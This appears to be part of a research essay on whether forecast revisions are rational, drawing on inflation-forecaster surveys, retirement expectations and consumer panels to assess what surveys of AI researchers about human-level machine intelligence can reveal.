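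The result for the inflation series depends on the method. Bordalo and colleagues found a pooled slope of 0.18. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found slopes of −0.199 for individuals and 1.118 for the average forecast, using forecasts of the same index from 1970 to 2020. Unlike Bordalo and colleagues, Broer and Kohlhas allowed each forecaster a habitual level of optimism, and they looked one quarter further ahead. A habitual optimist repeatedly forecasts too high and then revises downward, so pooling forecasters creates a misleading positive slope.

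Overreaction explains only a small part of the errors in these forecasts. In Broer and Kohlhas's regression, forecasters' own revisions account for about 2% of the variation in their errors.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the two patterns with "diagnostic expectations", the idea that people give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. In their estimates, forecasters react to news about 50% more than they should. In the earlier example, a forecaster with a signal of 4% would forecast 3.5% instead of 3%, and one with a signal of 0% would forecast 0.5%. The individual slope becomes −1/3. The average forecast can still move too little, because no forecaster knows the others' signals. When inflation is heading for 3%, the average only reaches 2.75%, and its slope is +1/3.

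### What the overreaction means

Careless answers could produce the same negative slope, just as they can make successive revisions seem to reverse. Bordalo and colleagues tried to rule this out by using revisions of the forecast for one quarter to predict errors in the forecast for another. The slopes stayed negative, so slips in single answers can't be the whole explanation. But someone who misjudges the economy at random will probably make related mistakes in all their forecasts for the year, which this check wouldn't remove. *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise* (Sung, 2021) shows that random errors in processing new information and remembering old information can together produce both patterns.

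Gemmi and Valchev think forecasters hold rational beliefs but don't report them. Many sell economic advice, and a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong attracts attention. This gives them a reason to exaggerate whatever sets them apart and play down what everyone knows. As this would predict, forecasters in the survey react too much to new information in general but too little to the previous round's published average. Gemmi and Valchev find no such bias in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay secret for five years.

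Bordalo and colleagues doubt that incentives explain everything, since the Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous. Gemmi and Valchev reply that its members also publish forecasts under their own names and, for convenience, submit the same numbers to the survey. If Gemmi and Valchev are right, the forecasters' real opinions are 20% to 80% less spread out than their answers. The exaggeration would also make the average answer more accurate, because it gives extra weight to private information, and errors in that information cancel out across the group.

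Broer and Kohlhas blame overconfidence. In their model, forecasters think their own information is more precise than it is, and better than other people's. They find that forecasters react too much to some public figures, including last quarter's inflation, and too little to others, such as exchange rates and unemployment. They also find overreaction to the previous round's average forecast, the opposite of what Gemmi and Valchev report. Gemmi and Valchev attribute the difference to how each paper measures the news. They use the gap between the published average and the forecaster's own previous forecast, while Broer and Kohlhas use the published average itself. A rational forecaster would pass both tests, because forecasters know both numbers when they forecast, so the disagreement is about which mistake forecasters make.

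Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (REH is the rational expectations hypothesis). They found that the slopes for individual forecasters change over time, which contradicts all eight models they examined, whether rational or behavioral. A slope calculated from fifty years of data uses information that nobody had partway through. If forecasters overreact in one decade and underreact in the next, an onlooker might not have known which way to bet, in which case the revisions would not count as predictable updating.

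### Forty forecasters with the same error

When a recession arrives unexpectedly, nearly every forecaster has predicted too much growth. Keane and Runkle therefore used a method that allows for shared errors, and their test did not reject rationality. If the errors of each pair of forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, 40 forecasters provide about as much information about the average error as two independent ones.

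Broer and Kohlhas's individual slope of −0.199 comes from 5,480 forecasts, but the evidence for it is much weaker than that number suggests. Under the usual assumption that errors are independent, their published F-statistic of 113.66 would put the slope nearly eleven standard errors from zero. With standard errors that allow for dependence within quarters and within each person's answers, the slope is three standard errors from zero, which is still significant.

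Keane and Runkle's favorable verdict doesn't necessarily conflict with the later findings of overreaction. In *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, they describe their test as checking whether forecasters' errors were predictable from information the forecasters had. The survey was at most 22 years old at the time. With that much data, and other things equal, a slope of −0.2 would be only about two standard errors from zero, so their test could easily have missed it.

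*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), using data downloaded in October 2025, finds that the errors of the survey's members are still significantly correlated for four major indicators. Using different theories and methods doesn't seem to prevent this. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), the errors of the Bank of England and of outside forecasters are barely distinguishable, possibly because both assume that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. AI researchers who extrapolate from the same benchmark charts may similarly be relying on each other's assumptions.

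Panels that cover many separate events suffer less from this problem. Stock analysts forecast the profits of thousands of companies, each with its own news. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) finds that analysts' errors rise steadily with the company's latest earnings surprise, which is public. This is stronger evidence that errors are predictable than forecasts of one country's inflation can provide, although recessions and booms still affect many companies at once.

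### When the panel itself changes

Bordalo and colleagues calculate that the average member stays for 23 quarters, so a 40-person panel would replace about seven people a year. Members also skip rounds. Suppose three forecasters predict inflation of 2%, 3% and 4%. Next quarter, the first two raise their forecasts by 0.2 points and the third doesn't answer. The published average falls from 3% to 2.7%, even though everyone who answered revised upward.

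In *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) documented changes in who responds to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They recommend following each forecaster's predictions over time and warn against the traditional practice of treating the survey's averages as a time series. In the version published in 2011, they limit the warning to cases where nobody knows what determines who is on the panel, which in practice covers most surveys.

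If members come and go at random, turnover has little effect on the average from one quarter to the next. Individual inflation forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.62 points, so replacing two of 40 members with randomly chosen newcomers would typically move the average by 0.03 points. News and other causes typically move it by 0.44 points. Bordalo and colleagues got similar results using only people who answered in both quarters, so changing membership probably doesn't explain why the average adjusts slowly.

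Non-random turnover is a bigger problem than random turnover because its effects can accumulate. If banks that expect trouble cut their economics departments first, the panel's average forecast will become more optimistic every year even if no one changes their mind.

### Predicting one's own retirement

Most tests on professional forecasters concern a quantity, such as inflation. Surveys of older workers have repeatedly asked when they expect to retire, which is more like asking when HLMI will arrive, since both questions concern the date of a one-time event. Retirement also has a statistical advantage because one person's failing health changes their own plans but not their neighbors', so thousands of respondents provide something like thousands of separate tests.

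An early study, *How Do the Elderly Form Expectations?* (Bernheim 1988), examined the Social Security benefits that people approaching retirement expected to receive. After correcting for errors in people's answers, Bernheim found that nothing in the earlier data predicted how these expectations changed.

Bernheim used instrumental variables to correct for errors in people's answers. These are other measurements that are related to a person's true expectation but not to the error in their answer, so they can isolate the part of the answer that reflects the true expectation. Without this correction, people whose first answers were unusually high would have seemed to lower their expectations later, as careless respondents do in any panel.

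Benítez-Silva and Dwyer (2005), in *The Rationality of Retirement Expectations and the Role of New Information*, tested retirement plans directly using the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans every two years. They corrected for reporting errors and for who remained in the sample. The second correction matters because people who have already retired no longer have an expected retirement date. Suppose three workers all expect to retire at 62. One retires at 60, and the other two now expect to retire at 63. The average for all three is still 62, but the average for the two still working has risen to 63.

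With these corrections, retirement expectations were consistent with rationality. On average, people had allowed for most of the uncertain events that later affected them. Exceptions included some health shocks and the need for extra private health insurance. Their working-paper version, *What to Expect when you are Expecting Rationality*, also allows for lasting differences between people that the survey doesn't measure. In *Expectation Formation of Older Married Couples and the Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, they extended the test to husbands and wives, whose plans depend on each other.

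People can pass this test and still predict their retirement inaccurately. *The Welfare Cost of Retirement Uncertainty* (Caliendo, Casanova and colleagues, 2016) reports that the gap between expected and actual retirement dates has a standard deviation of about six years. Each answer may also be inexact. *Retirement Expectations* (Kézdi and Shapiro, 2021) finds that stated expectations are excellent predictors of retirement, but that the relationship is substantially weaker than it would be if the answers were exact. After Kézdi and Shapiro adjust for this, most other facts about a person add little to the prediction.

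Ordinary people can therefore revise the expected date of a major event about as well as the theory requires, although their individual forecasts are often wrong by years. But people have watched parents and colleagues retire, and they partly control their own retirement date, so they can make a forecast come true by handing in their notice. AI researchers have no previous arrivals of HLMI to learn from, and one researcher's forecast has almost no effect on when it arrives. The main news about HLMI also reaches all researchers at once, so their forecasts lack the statistical advantage of the retirement forecasts.

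### How interviews change the people interviewed

The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations is a rotating panel. It interviews about 1,300 household heads a month, about 150 of them for the first time, and keeps each for up to a year. In any month, people on their first, second and third interviews answer the same questions after hearing the same news. Their answers differ, though they should be about the same.

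Kim and Binder (2023) show that repeat survey respondents expect lower inflation than newcomers and are less uncertain about it, especially if they were very uncertain at first. Being asked seems to make people look up the answer or pay more attention to prices. Newcomers' expectations also depend more on the price of oil. The difference in expected inflation between first and third interviews is usually about two percentage points, which is very large given that central banks try to keep inflation near 2%.

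Gautier and Montornes (2025) found the same thing in the European Central Bank's consumer panel, where expected inflation for the coming year starts to fall at the second interview. By the twelfth, it is about two percentage points lower than at the first, and then it stays there. Long-run expectations fall less.

This fall looks like a predictable revision. If thousands of households look up the inflation rate and lower their answers by two points on average, their first answers were too high given information that anyone could have found. But some households may have understood the question better the second time and changed their answers without changing their beliefs. We can't tell these explanations apart using the numbers alone.

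People who leave the panel can create a similar pattern. Suppose half of the newcomers expect 4% inflation and half expect 8%, and half of those expecting 8% quit by the third interview. The average falls from 6% to 5.3% even though nobody changed their mind. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the two answers only for people who stayed, but still won't know how those who quit would have revised theirs.

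Learning from the survey makes the average too low by a roughly constant amount in a rotating panel with a steady flow of newcomers, so it barely distorts the trend. If a panel instead starts with all new respondents and keeps them, the whole effect appears as a decline over the first few rounds. The University of Texas' *What's Happening with Inflation Expectations* (2025) argues that people are no longer representative after their first interview and that analysts shouldn't use their later answers. This is reasonable advice for measuring what the public thinks, but it would reduce the panel to a repeated cross-section, and analysts could no longer see how each person's expectations changed.

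AI experts know far more about their subject than most households know about inflation, so they should learn less from taking a survey. But they can still learn something, since fewer than one in twelve of the 2023 ESPAI respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. A researcher who has to name a date in one round may well discuss it with colleagues before the next. In a panel like LEAP, the first few revisions could partly reflect this extra thinking.

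### From inflation to AI

The contrast between averages and individuals should apply to AI surveys too, since researchers at different companies and universities see different experiments. The contrast should be weaker when most of the news is public. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, making more information public lowers the average slope and leaves the individual slope unchanged. This may be why the average forecast of the ten-year Treasury rate, a rate anyone can look up at any time, shows no sluggishness. After ChatGPT, much of the important news about AI was public, but leading labs also had models that outsiders had not seen.

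The regressions are harder to apply to HLMI forecasts because they need outcomes. A new inflation figure comes out every quarter, so Broer and Kohlhas could compare the average forecast with the outcome 196 times. Nobody has yet been able to make this comparison for HLMI. Analysts can test whether one revision of an HLMI forecast predicts the next, but this test can't detect a group that has been wrong from the start and has never revised its forecast.

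Forecasts on short-range AI questions can be checked against outcomes, but a useful test takes many survey rounds. Suppose AI experts forecast next year's benchmark scores every quarter for three years, and their forecasts were as noisy as those for inflation. With 12 observations instead of 196, the standard error of the average slope would rise from 0.29 to about 1.2, so a slope as large as the well-known one for inflation would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. The standard error of the individual slope would be about 0.27, which is larger than the overreaction Broer and Kohlhas found.

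Good results on such questions would still be weak evidence about forecasts for 2047. De Silva and Thesmar's *Noise in Expectations* found that both noise and bias in analysts' forecasts of company earnings increase steadily with the time horizon. The analysts beat statistical models at short range but lost to them at long range.

Long-term interest rates, which moved mainly in one direction for decades, may be the economic series most like AI. From 1992 to 2016, the average forecast of the ten-year Treasury rate was too high by about half a percentage point. Forecasters lowered it by an average of 0.13 percentage points each quarter. If the quarterly revisions were independent, that average would be about 3.5 standard errors below zero. Bordalo and colleagues attribute this pattern to forecasters adjusting only partially to the continuing fall in rates.

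Critics say much the same about AI researchers, who they think keep expecting progress to slow down. The interest rate forecasts show that a panel of well-informed professionals can revise in the same direction for 25 years, but not whether they should have known better. Someone who remembered the high rates of the early 1980s could reasonably have given some weight to their return, even though the forecast would have been wrong every quarter that they didn't return.
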